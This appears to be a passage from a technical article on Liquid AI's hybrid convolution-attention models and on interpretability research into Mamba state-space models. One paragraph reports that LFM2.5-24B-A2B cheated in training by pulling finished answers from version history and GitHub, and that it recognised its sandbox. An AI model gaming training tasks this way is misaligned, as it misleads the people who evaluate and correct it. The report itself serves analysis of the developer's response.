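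This result is limited evidence about the quality of liquid networks, because a CfC model might have matched LFM2's quality and lost on speed alone. A CfC has to read a prompt one token at a time, which is a severe handicap when the time to the first token matters. According to the launch post, short convolutions also won partly because existing software for phone processors runs them well. The technical report describes the outcome without giving scores for the losing candidates or reporting how the CfC fared.

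The search that selected LFM2's design did not use interpretability as a criterion, so any interpretability the model has is a by-product of its other properties.

### Inside a gated short convolution

A gated short convolution receives one vector h per token. In LFM2-1.2B, the version with 1.2 billion parameters, each vector has 2,048 entries, or channels. The block works in four steps:

(B, C, h̃) = Linear(h)
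y = B⊙h̃
z = Conv₃(y)
o = Linear_out(C⊙z)

The first step uses a learned matrix to turn each token's vector into three vectors of the same length, two gates (B and C) and the content (h̃). The second step multiplies h̃ by B, channel by channel. The third step, a convolution, replaces each value with a weighted sum of the same channel's values at the current token and the two before it. The final step multiplies the result by C and passes it through another learned matrix, which mixes the channels.

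Suppose one channel has content 1, 2 and 4 at three successive tokens, and B is 1, 0 and 0.5. The gated values are 1, 0 and 2. With convolution weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is 0.2·1 + 0.3·0 + 0.5·2 = 1.2. If C is 0.5 at the last token, the channel passes on 0.6. The first gate, B, removed the middle token's contribution. If B had been 1 at that token, the channel would have passed on 0.9.

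The convolution accounts for almost none of the block's weights. It has three per channel, or 6,144 in total, while the first matrix (2,048 × 6,144) and the last (2,048 × 2,048) together have about 16.8 million. Applying the same arithmetic to the dimensions in the technical report gives an inventory of the whole model's weights.

| Part of LFM2-1.2B | Number | Weights in each | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
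| Gated short convolution | 10 | 16.8 million | 168 million |
| Attention | 6 | 10.5 million | 63 million |
| Feed-forward block | 16 | 50.3 million | 805 million |
| Table of token vectors | 1 | 134 million | 134 million |

The model has 1.17 billion weights in total, assuming it uses the same table to read and write tokens. Feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, hold more than two thirds of the weights. These blocks are a standard type, called SwiGLU, that many transformers also use.

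An engineer can use signal processing to read each channel's three convolution weights directly. For example, weights of 0, −1 and 1 compute the change since the previous token, and three equal weights compute an average. But the ten convolution layers have only 61,440 such weights in total, about one in 19,000 of the model's weights. To know what a channel is averaging, the engineer would also have to understand the millions of weights that determine its input. The driving controller had a milder form of this problem, because the 19 neurons that Hasani drew one by one held only 1.3% of its parameters.

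The design's appeal is its low memory use. To produce the next token, a convolution layer needs only the last two gated vectors, however long the text is. At LFM2's maximum context length of 32,768 tokens, the ten convolution layers of the 1.2B model hold about 41,000 numbers in memory, and the six attention layers hold about 200 million. If all 16 layers used the same kind of attention, they would hold about 540 million.

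### Layer counts from LFM2 to LFM3

The balance between the two kinds of layer varies with size and has shifted in the newest generation.

| Model | Layers | Gated convolution | Attention | Tokens per convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M, 700M and 1.2B | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 | 22 | 8 | 3 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 24 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 24 | 13 | 5 sliding-window, 6 global | 7 |

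LFM2-8B-A1B is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 32 alternative feed-forward networks, and a small router picks four of them for each token, so only 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters are active at a time.

LFM2.5 followed in 2026 and kept the basic design. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) introduces the largest and last model of that generation, which has 40 layers, 64 experts per mixture block and the same combination of gated short convolutions and attention. The main architectural changes from its predecessor were a larger vocabulary and a longer context.

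LFM3 changed more, moving closer to a transformer as Liquid AI sought more capability from a small model. *Introducing LFM3* (October 27, 2026) says that the company repeated the search with 14 combinations of device and software. It tried replacing some of the convolutions with other blocks, and sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 256 tokens, gave the best balance of quality and speed. Counting both kinds, attention now makes up 11 of the 24 layers, or 46%, compared with 38% in LFM2-1.2B.

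LFM3 also gates attention. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and a sigmoid gate scales each head's output. A researcher could record these gates and rule out any head whose gate is near zero for a given token. Liquid AI says it added the gates for other reasons, to make training more stable and to reduce the extreme values that cause problems in model compression.

### What remains of the liquid idea

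Liquid AI's commercial models retain one element of liquid networks, multiplication by quantities that the network computes from its input. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that after the search had removed the team's own preferences, only the double gating was left. But LSTMs used this kind of gating long before liquid networks did, and the LFM2 launch post describes the LTC's gates as a continuous-time generalisation of gating in recurrent networks.

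LFM2's block is more closely related to several other designs than to the LTC. According to the technical report, one group of researchers put gates around a state-space layer, a second added a short convolution and more gating in a model called H3, and a third used a long convolution in a model called Hyena. Shortening Hyena's long convolution to three tokens gives essentially the block in LFM2. Two of Hyena's designers, Michael Poli and Stefano Massaroli, also coauthored the STAR paper.

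Liquid AI's commercial models no longer use the liquid time constant. In an LTC, the input changes how long a neuron retains information, whereas in a gated short convolution it changes how strongly a token counts. The token's direct influence within one convolution block always ends two tokens later (or six in LFM3). Liquid AI uses the vocabulary of dynamical systems accurately when it describes the short convolutions as linear systems that converge to zero after a finite time. But nothing in the block solves a differential equation or represents elapsed time, so an engineer has no time constant to plot.

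The boundedness theorems do not apply to LFM2 either, because they concern the LTC equation. LFM2's gates are plain linear outputs that can be negative or larger than one. The model rescales each token's vector to a standard size before every block, which keeps the block's output finite, but transformers commonly do the same.

Liquid AI's commercial models also lack the sparse, worm-like wiring. The driving controller had 253 synapses, and a person could follow a path from an input to the motor neuron. In LFM2, the matrices before and after the convolution connect every channel to every other. The larger models are sparse in a different sense, because a router selects a few experts separately for each token, but each expert is densely connected.

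Size may matter most for the original claim. Rus told VentureBeat that the group could no longer extract a decision tree from a network of 100,000 neurons, and LFM2-1.2B has 131,072 hidden units in its feed-forward blocks alone.

Descriptions of the LFMs tend to blur these differences. McKinsey introduced them as a new generation of models that the founders pioneered at MIT, and wrote that the company does not design transformer models. LFM2 isn't a pure transformer, but its attention layers, feed-forward blocks and normalisation are all standard transformer parts. Razzaq and colleagues are more careful in their survey, which describes LFM2 as scaling "liquid-inspired" architectures to billions of parameters. The technical report also uses the word "inspired" to describe the connection.

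There seems to be no published LTC or CfC with a billion parameters. In their history of liquid networks, Razzaq and colleagues name only one family of that size, LFM2. Early in the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hasani said that the closed-form solution made networks of billions of neurons possible. But the practical limit given later in the interview was ten million neurons, which is only about 70 million parameters at seven per neuron. The liquid networks that Hasani described as running on a Raspberry Pi are even smaller, at 1 to 25 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, the largest would have about six million parameters.

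*Liquid Gated Attention*, by three researchers at Jilin University, keeps much more of the original idea in a form that runs in parallel. Its gate is the exponential factor from the solution of the altered one-neuron LTC equation, where t is the real time between observations. The researchers estimate the integral in this factor from the inputs at the start and end of the interval. They also expand the state from a single number to a matrix that works like an attention layer's memory.

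As with Liquid-S4, the trade-off for parallel computation is that f no longer depends on the state. A further step rescales the total decay over a sequence, and the paper describes the result as inspired by continuous time rather than as an exact solution of the LTC equation. The researchers tested it on 16 time-series datasets and do not present it as a language model, so the paper doesn't show whether liquid dynamics would work at the scale of the LFMs.

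### What the company says now and what outsiders can inspect

In its recent technical publications, Liquid AI argues for its models mainly on grounds of efficiency. The LFM2 report lists four main contributions: the hybrid design, cheaper pre-training, training for use on devices, and versions for images, speech and search. Its discussion of related work describes interpretability as a property of LTC networks on time-series tasks, citing work on the small control networks, but the report doesn't claim it for LFM2. For the LFM3 launch, Liquid AI highlighted capability per parameter, support for several kinds of input, small size and easy customisation.

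Liquid AI supports its efficiency claims with measurements. On a Samsung Galaxy S25 with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, LFM2-1.2B generated 70 tokens a second, compared with 55 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and 40 for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, but Google's Gemma-3-1B processed prompts faster. The company also reports that LFM3-1.7B outperforms LFM2.5-2.6B with 35% fewer parameters. It has published no comparable figures for interpretability, such as the share of errors that its engineers can trace to a cause inside the model.

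Liquid AI recently had a good opportunity to demonstrate the "white box", when it found that LFM2.5-24B-A2B was cheating while being trained to use tools and write code. The model searched for finished answers in a project's version history and on sites such as GitHub, and it worked out that it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Liquid AI wrote that the behaviour "might be explained" by similar patterns in the training data, and it sensibly tightened the sandboxes. A product announcement may leave out internal analysis, but we would expect a tentative explanation and an external fix from the developer of any large language model, and they fall well short of the layer-by-layer diagnosis that Hasani described to Info-Tech Research Group.

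The company has become more open about its models since 2024. It has released the weights of LFM2, LFM2.5 and LFM3, often from both before and after the final stages of training. In June 2026 its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, listed 129 models and one paper, the LFM2 report. LFM2's licence allows free academic use, and free commercial use by companies with revenue under $10 million.

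Anyone with a suitable computer can therefore intervene on LFM2, which the driving study did not do with its 19 neurons. A researcher could record the gates B and C for every token, set one of them to zero, or switch off a whole attention layer. The equations and layer counts show where to intervene.

Other parts remain closed. Liquid AI describes LFM2's training text only in outline, as about 75% English, 20% other languages and 5% code, from the web and licensed sources. LFM2's main training signal came from the outputs of an older model, LFM1-7B, from a generation whose design the company described only in general terms. An outsider who finds an odd behaviour in LFM2 can look for the mechanism in the weights, but cannot check whether the behaviour came from the training text or from the older model.

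## Tracing which inputs matter in a state-space layer

The LFM2 search rejected state-space layers, but several other language models use them, and researchers have inspected such models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are therefore the closest available test of how readable an input-dependent memory stays at scale. The methods below mostly show which inputs mattered for an output, which is the weaker kind of interpretability.

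### The step size as a time constant

A Mamba layer divides its input into channels, and each channel has a small hidden state of its own. For a single number h in that state, the update is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ
yₜ = cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the channel's input at token t and yₜ is its output. In an ordinary SSM, a, b and c are fixed. Mamba calculates them again at every token, using a positive number called the step size, Δₜ:

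aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), bₜ = ΔₜBₜ

A is a learned negative constant, while Δₜ, Bₜ and cₜ depend on the input.

The step size Δ sets a time constant that varies with the input. If Δ were constant, the time constant would be 1/(Δ|A|) tokens. With A = −1, a step size of 0.1 gives a = 0.90 and a time constant of ten tokens, while a step size of 2 gives a = 0.14 and a time constant of half a token. Because Δ also appears in b, a large step size both erases most of the old state and gives the current token a large weight in the new one.

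The LTC's f has the same double role, so liquid networks are not the only ones with time constants that depend on the input. Unlike in an LTC, the input can also lengthen a Mamba layer's memory, because a step size close to zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

An engineer can record Δ at every token, but these values may not show what matters. In Mamba-2, a later version, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share one step size. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, picked out the heads whose step size responded specifically to the start of a text, then intervened on them. Perturbing the input-dependent part of Δ changed the model's prediction error by at most 0.16 nats. (An increase of one nat divides the probability the model gives the correct token by about 2.7.) Suppressing the same heads' output changed the error by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In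 the largest model, a second set of heads had at least as large an effect, although it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first.

So the heads mattered, but apparently not through the quantity used to select them. In the original Mamba, where each channel has its own step size, the effect did come from the channels that Jiang and Zhang selected.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Because the update is linear in h, we can write each output as a sum over earlier tokens. Starting from an empty state, h₁ = b₁x₁ and h₂ = a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. In general, the weight of token j in output t is

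wₜⱼ = cₜ(aⱼ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ)bⱼ

Suppose b is 1, 0.2 and 0.8 at three successive tokens, with a₂ = 0.5, a₃ = 0.9 and c₃ = 1. In the third output, the first token has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, the second has 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the third has 0.8.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) calls these weights hidden attention because the output is a weighted sum of tokens whose weights depend on the input, as in a transformer. The weights are exact for the state-space step. But they can be negative, need not add up to one, and depend on all the tokens in between, each of which contributes a factor a. Ali and colleagues use this dependence to prove that, under simplifying assumptions, one Mamba channel can count the current run of ones in a string of zeros and ones, while a single attention head cannot. The channel does this by resetting its state at each zero.

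The dependence also makes the weights unreliable for predicting what would happen if a token changed. In the example, if every x equals 1, the output is 1.43 and the second token seems to contribute 0.18 of it. If the second token is replaced with one whose step size is practically zero, the new token writes nothing and a₂ rises to 1. The first token's weight then doubles to 0.9, and the output rises to 1.7. The original second token was lowering the output because it erased half of what the first had stored. Transformers have a related problem, because attention weights sum to a fixed total and removing one token raises the weights of the others. In both designs, measuring how much a weight matters requires an intervention, such as a knockout experiment that cuts one token's influence on another.

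A state-space layer also produces too many maps to inspect individually. A tiny vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own map, while a transformer of similar size has three attention heads per layer. Ali and colleagues average the maps over channels, which can cancel out contributions with opposite signs.

### Adding the convolution and the gate

Hidden attention covers only one part of a Mamba block. Before the state-space update, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the block then applies SiLU, which multiplies each value by its sigmoid. After the update, the block multiplies the output by an input-dependent gate. Later layers mix the tokens again, so a vector deep in the network no longer represents only the token at its position.

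The same three researchers soon extended the method to the whole block. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) writes the block as a product of four matrices, for the gate, the hidden attention, the activation and the convolution. To test each part's contribution in a vision Mamba, the researchers left parts out and compared the resulting maps with the true outlines of objects in photographs. The full version labelled 79.6% of pixels correctly as object or background. Accuracy fell to 75.1% without the gate and 70.0% without the convolution, but only to 79.3% without the activation.

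The state-space part alone scored 72.4%, higher than the version that included everything except the convolution, so a more complete account of a layer is not always more accurate. The result also suggests that short convolutions like those in LFM2 should be studied separately. Tracing inputs through one LFM2 convolution block should be easier than through a Mamba block, because it has no recurrence to unroll. The difficulty comes from stacking the blocks and alternating them with attention.

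### Passing relevance backwards

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces a decision backwards through the whole network. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's score for its answer and divides that score among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words or pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer, a rule called conservation. The simplest version of LRP multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it (gradient × input), which conserves the total in a linear network without constant terms.

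In Mamba, the simple version breaks the rule at SiLU, in the state-space update and at the gate. The gate, which is the easiest case to follow, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If both equal x and x is 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient × input gives 18. MambaLRP corrects this doubling by treating half of the product as a constant. It also treats the sigmoid inside SiLU and a, b and c in the state-space update as constants. The software then needs only one forward and one backward pass. In one setup, this took 0.43 seconds for a 130-million-parameter Mamba, compared with 23 seconds for Integrated Gradients, a standard method that repeats the calculation many times.

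Freezing a, b and c assigns relevance through the hidden-attention weights, so a token gets none for changing the step size. In the three-token example, this rule would give the second token a positive relevance of 0.18, even though replacing that token raised the output.

To test the method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks. They also tested Vim-S, a small vision Mamba. They gradually removed parts of each input, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and tracked the model's score for its original answer. The gap between the two curves is large if the explanation is faithful and near zero if the ranking is random. The table gives the gap for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the text tasks and for Vim-S on images.

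| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −1.53 | −0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 4.31 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 3.85 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the Mamba corrections | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 5.09 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 5.64 | 4.72 |

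MambaLRP also came first at the two smaller sizes. The correction to the state-space update mattered most. Without it, the score on images fell from 4.72 to 0.14, while removing the gate correction lowered it only to 4.02. The scores are in units of each model's raw output, so they are useful for ranking methods on one model but not for judging whether a large Mamba is easier to explain than a small one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own version of the hidden-attention method for language, because no code for it was available.

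The method also revealed a correct answer drawn partly from the wrong source. The researchers hid the passkey 6300 in a long text and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to retrieve it. The model answered correctly, but the method traced the last part of the number to a decoy sentence about room 6300, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

A newer method, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), accounts for the interactions that MambaLRP freezes. It measures contributions relative to a reference input and uses separate rules to divide credit where parts of the state-space update interact. On two sizes of VMamba, another vision model, it was more faithful on average than MambaLRP and Integrated Gradients in tests that replaced pixels with the mean colour.

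### Tracing one token's contribution to another

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) returns to analyzing single layers but keeps all the channels together. It splits a layer's output vector at each position into one vector per earlier token, accounting for the convolution, the gate and the final matrix. The length of each vector can serve as a measure of that token's importance, which gives one map per layer instead of thousands.

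SiLU prevents an exact split by token, because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the results. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. LaTIM approximates the split by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. The resulting error grew from 0.21 per layer in the first third of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 to 0.57 in the last third.

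Pitorro and Treviso also removed the SiLU before the state-space update and trained the model further. This made the split exact and barely changed translation quality (83.3 on a standard scale, compared with 83.4 for the original). Researchers rarely change an architecture to make it easier to explain and measure how the change affects performance. The exact split only slightly improved the maps' accuracy in matching words between the two languages, with an error of 0.46 compared with 0.47 for the approximate version.

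The LaTIM paper tests its method on a task with a known answer, using eight-layer models with 13 million parameters trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A correct map should link each copied token to the original token or its immediate neighbours. The table gives average precision, which is 1 for a perfect map.

| Method | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
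| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, best other variant | 0.47 | 0.71 |

LaTIM recovered the pattern much better in Mamba-2 than in the original Mamba, so how well an explanation works can vary widely even between two versions of one architecture. MambaLRP did poorly on the copying test despite its success in the removal tests. The removal tests measure how well a method finds the words that affect the final answer, while the copying test measures how well it shows the way tokens interact in the layer where the copying happens.

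The results on translation were more mixed. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned models with 130 and 370 million parameters to translate German into English, then compared the maps with human word alignments. For the larger original Mamba model, LaTIM's error was 0.44 in its best layer, compared with 0.85 for hidden attention. With all layers pooled, MambaLRP's error was 0.47 and LaTIM's was 0.69. LaTIM therefore works well when the best layer is known, but a new task has no reference answers for choosing that layer.

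The maps can still help diagnose a fault. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 always found a single passkey in a text of about 1,000 tokens, but succeeded only 58% of the time when there were two and 33% when there were four. In a failed case, LaTIM showed weight on both the correct number and the wrong number the model gave. The hidden-attention map of the same text highlighted several irrelevant words instead.

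### A score from control theory

Hasani has argued that control theory makes Liquid AI's models easier to inspect, and Mabrok and Zafari (2025), two researchers at Qatar University, have tried a similar approach on Mamba in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*. They start from two standard ideas. Controllability is how far an input can steer a system's state, and observability is how much of the state shows up in the output. Their Influence Score adds up the size of a token's effect on its own output and all later ones. In the three-token example, with c = 1 throughout, the first token would score 1 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.95, the second 0.38 and the third 0.8. Software can calculate all the scores in one backward sweep through the text.

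Unlike this calculation, the published formula leaves out the last decay factor for each later output, so the first token would score 2.5. The published algorithm also uses B without multiplying it by the step size, so a token that the model almost skips can still get a high score.

Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to one Mamba model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, varying the prompts, the randomness of the output and the amount of noise in the text. Average scores were higher in the larger models, and 6 to 11 times higher in late layers than in early ones. They conclude that the score is a promising diagnostic tool, but they did not test whether it was faithful, for instance by deleting high-scoring tokens to see whether the answer changed.

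Some of the findings also conflict. According to the abstract, content words ranked above function words in only one of the three models, but the results section reports this ranking for all three. The results section also reports that early tokens have more influence, while the discussion concludes that tokens at the end have the most. Summing a token's influence over later outputs favours early tokens anyway, because more outputs follow them. Control theory may yet produce a good explanation method for these models, but this study's evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for MambaLRP and LaTIM.

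### Mamba and transformers on the same tests

The best comparison with transformers comes from image classifiers of similar size. Researchers blacked out pixels in order of relevance and averaged the classifier's accuracy as more of the image disappeared. They also measured how well the relevance maps matched the outlines of objects. The table gives the results in percent for the strongest method in each study.

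| Network and method | Accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 |
| Mamba, Ali and colleagues | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
| Mamba, Wolf and colleagues | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6 |

With the first method, Mamba was behind the transformer on all three measures. Once Wolf and colleagues included the convolution and the gate, Mamba was ahead on all three, though only slightly on the outlines. Only the method of explaining this type of network had changed. The transformer's figures stayed the same because both studies used a transformer method from 2021, and a newer one might well reverse the order again.

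The measures also depend on the classifier being explained. A more accurate classifier starts from a higher accuracy, and Ali and colleagues suspected that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower both accuracy figures. They warned against using such tests to call one model more explainable than another. Attribution seems to work about equally well in the two designs, though reaching this level in Mamba took extra work on the convolution, the gate and the changing parameters. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of three kinds of image classifier with where people look, notes that few studies have examined explanation methods for Mamba thoroughly.

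For language models, the evidence doesn't show whether state-space networks or transformers are easier to interpret. Ali and colleagues compared a small Mamba with BERT, an older transformer, on film reviews and found the explanations similarly good, but they plotted the results separately because the two models' outputs have different scales. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a 130-million-parameter Mamba and an 8-billion-parameter transformer, Llama-3. Both models relied mostly on recent tokens, but Llama-3 made more use of tokens at middle distances. These two models differ sixtyfold in size and were trained differently, so the comparison can't show which architecture is easier to explain. It also measured where the relevant tokens were, not whether the explanations were faithful.

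## Finding facts and circuits inside Mamba

Attribution methods trace an answer back to words in the input, but they don't show which internal parts of the model produced it. Finding those parts takes interventions. Researchers developed most intervention methods on transformers, so applying them to Mamba also shows how well they work on a model without attention.

### Activation patching on one fact

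*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) uses activation patching to find which internal values matter when the model correctly completes a fact, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. The method runs the model three times. The clean run uses the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saves every internal value. The corrupted run replaces Jordan with Pelé, and the model outputs "soccer". The patched run repeats the Pelé prompt but overwrites one internal value with the one saved from the clean run, then continues the computation.

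If "basketball" becomes likely again, the restored value must have carried relevant information about Jordan. The indirect effect (IE) measures how much of the answer returns:

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball" in one of the runs. If it is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, which means that restoring that one value brought back 60% of the lost probability.

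Researchers can also do the reverse and put a corrupted value into the clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes restoring a clean value as a test of sufficiency and inserting a corrupted one as a test of necessity. The two tests can give different results. If two components carry the same information, restoring either may bring the answer back, while corrupting only one may change nothing.

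### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues applied the method to the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, which has 64 layers, and to Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They used 400 facts of six kinds, such as the capital of a country or the headquarters of a company.

In Mamba, restoring a token's vector had a strong effect at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in layers up to about 46. At the last token of the prompt ("played"), the effect was negligible up to layer 46 and then jumped to 1. This late effect is partly built into the test, because the final position's vector already contains most of the answer near the end of the computation. The early effect is more informative, and suggests that the model gathers facts about Jordan as soon as it has read the full name. Other researchers had found the same pattern in GPT models.

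The two architectures differ more at the level of individual components. In Pythia, the feed-forward blocks matter at the subject and not at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no feed-forward blocks, and Sharma and colleagues found no component that played only this role. The output of the state-space step mattered only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in a transformer. The matrix that produces each block's final output mattered most in both places. Mamba's layers were more sharply specialised than Pythia's, but its components were less clearly so.

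To test how simply the model gets from a subject to an answer, the researchers also replaced the later layers' computation with a single linear formula estimated from five examples of each kind of fact. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the task of language modelling may explain these similarities. A model that reads from left to right can't recognise a subject until the end of its name, and facts about the subject are useful from then on. If this explanation is right, part of what makes fact recall easy to locate comes from the task, not from attention or a state-space memory.

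### Rewriting a fact

Locating a fact should help an engineer change it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from transformer research, treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table that maps a key vector k to a value vector v. To make the model output "England" as the country where Emmanuel Macron is president, ROME records the key that reaches W at the end of Macron's name. It then searches for a value that produces this output, and adds a small correction Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. Because Δ has rank one, it can shift the matrix's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

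Sharma and colleagues tried editing 2,000 invented facts into three of the matrices in a Mamba block. They checked whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this held for rephrased prompts, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits to any of the three matrices could succeed in a range of early and middle layers, as they do in the transformer Pythia. The output matrix gave the best results overall, though its scores fell after about layer 43. Early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution and state-space step often failed on rephrased prompts.

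A successful edit shows that an engineer can override the model's answer by changing that matrix, which is useful, but it doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues had already shown for transformers that the places patching identifies are not always the best places to edit.

### Cutting one token off from another

Patching finds important values but doesn't show how information moves between tokens. In a transformer, a researcher can block one direct route between two tokens by setting the attention weight between them to zero. Mamba's hidden-attention weights allow a similar intervention, but the short convolution has already mixed each token into the next few. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted one token's hidden-attention contribution, the model could often still use information from that token. They therefore replaced the token's input to the convolution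 with an average value, which blocked its information from all later tokens at once.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to cutting single connections. They set the hidden-attention weight between two tokens to zero in nine consecutive layers and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They used 672 prompts, such as one asking who owns Beats Music, that every model in the main comparison completed correctly. They tested Mamba and Mamba-2 at three sizes each, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba. They also tested the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The table shows the effect of cutting different tokens off from the prompt's last token.

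| Tokens cut off | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation ("is owned by") | Large drop in early layers | Drop, then rise, in late layers | Drop, then rise, in late layers |
| First token | Strong effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop, then sharp rise, in late layers | Little effect |

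The subject result appeared in every model, about 70% of the way through the layers. Sharma and colleagues' coarser method had pointed to nearly the same depth, layers 43 to 48 of 64. Two different interventions therefore give similar estimates of the depth at which the model passes information about the subject to the position where it will answer. The other rows show that an engineer can't assume that findings about GPT-2 apply to Mamba, or even that findings about Mamba apply to Mamba-2.

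In the original Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers pushed the probability of the correct answer close to 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this odd result. The cut may raise the probability of whichever answer the model already ranks first. The prompts included only questions that the model got right, so this would always look like an improvement. A test on prompts that the model gets wrong would settle the question.

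Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's channels by how fast their memory fades. Cutting only the slowest-fading third of the channels between the subject and the last token had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-fading third had little or no effect. Engineers can therefore use the learned decay rates, which are something like time constants, to choose which channels to examine first. The result is partly true by construction, though, because a channel whose memory fades within a few tokens has little left to cut.

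Their method doesn't alter the convolution or the gate, so some information about the subject can still reach the state through neighbouring tokens. The measured drops may therefore understate how much the model depends on that information.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Describing a circuit requires more than locating information. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit Mamba uses to perform a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2. The model reads a text such as "Anna, Ben and Carla went to the shop. Ben and Carla gave a book to" and must supply the name that appeared only once, Anna. They used a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, which got about 96% of such prompts right.

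Layer 39 stood out in several tests. The model still worked after losing the output of most single layers, but not after losing that of layer 0 or layer 39. In another test, the researchers blocked every layer from passing prompt-specific information between tokens, then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but 82% of the sets lacked layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems to process each name at its own position rather than move information between tokens.

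Inside layer 39, names entered the hidden state one token late. The information about Anna, for instance, arrived at the comma after her name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved it there. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's weights for each relative position separately. The previous token's position was the one that mattered, so the convolution in layer 39 does the shifting.

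After finding where the model stored the names, the researchers could replace one name with another. For each name, they averaged the values entering layer 39's state-space step over 50 to 100 prompts. They then subtracted one name's average from the values for a prompt and added another's. The model came to prefer the new name in more than 95% of cases, so layer 39 represents names in a form that researchers can change by simple addition. Almost all of the layer's useful output went to the last token. Cutting all its other outgoing connections in one version of the circuit reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

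A name's average worked equally well in any of the first three name positions but much less well in the fourth or fifth, where names appear for the second time. The model must therefore mark repeated names somehow, which is the central step of the task because the answer is the name that isn't repeated. The convolution in layer 39 can't do this because it reaches back only two tokens in practice. The weights for the third are always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. Some earlier layer must compare the two mentions, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't show which. They also don't explain what layer 15 does, how later layers turn the result into a word, or why the names shift at all.

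The shift fits other evidence that Mamba relies on its convolution for short distances. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models on an artificial task with three adjacent numbers, two of which stood for operations on the third. Blocking the relevant connections in the state-space step barely changed the answers, but copying the convolution's output from one sequence to another also transferred the answer. Anyone who inspects only the hidden state of such a model would miss this computation. LFM2's convolutions also span three tokens, so researchers could use the same position-by-position patching to look for similar shifts there.

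### The state sink in Mamba-2

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso described their circuit as partial. Jiang and Zhang used a behaviour in Mamba-2 that they call the state sink to examine whether more than one circuit could pass the same tests.

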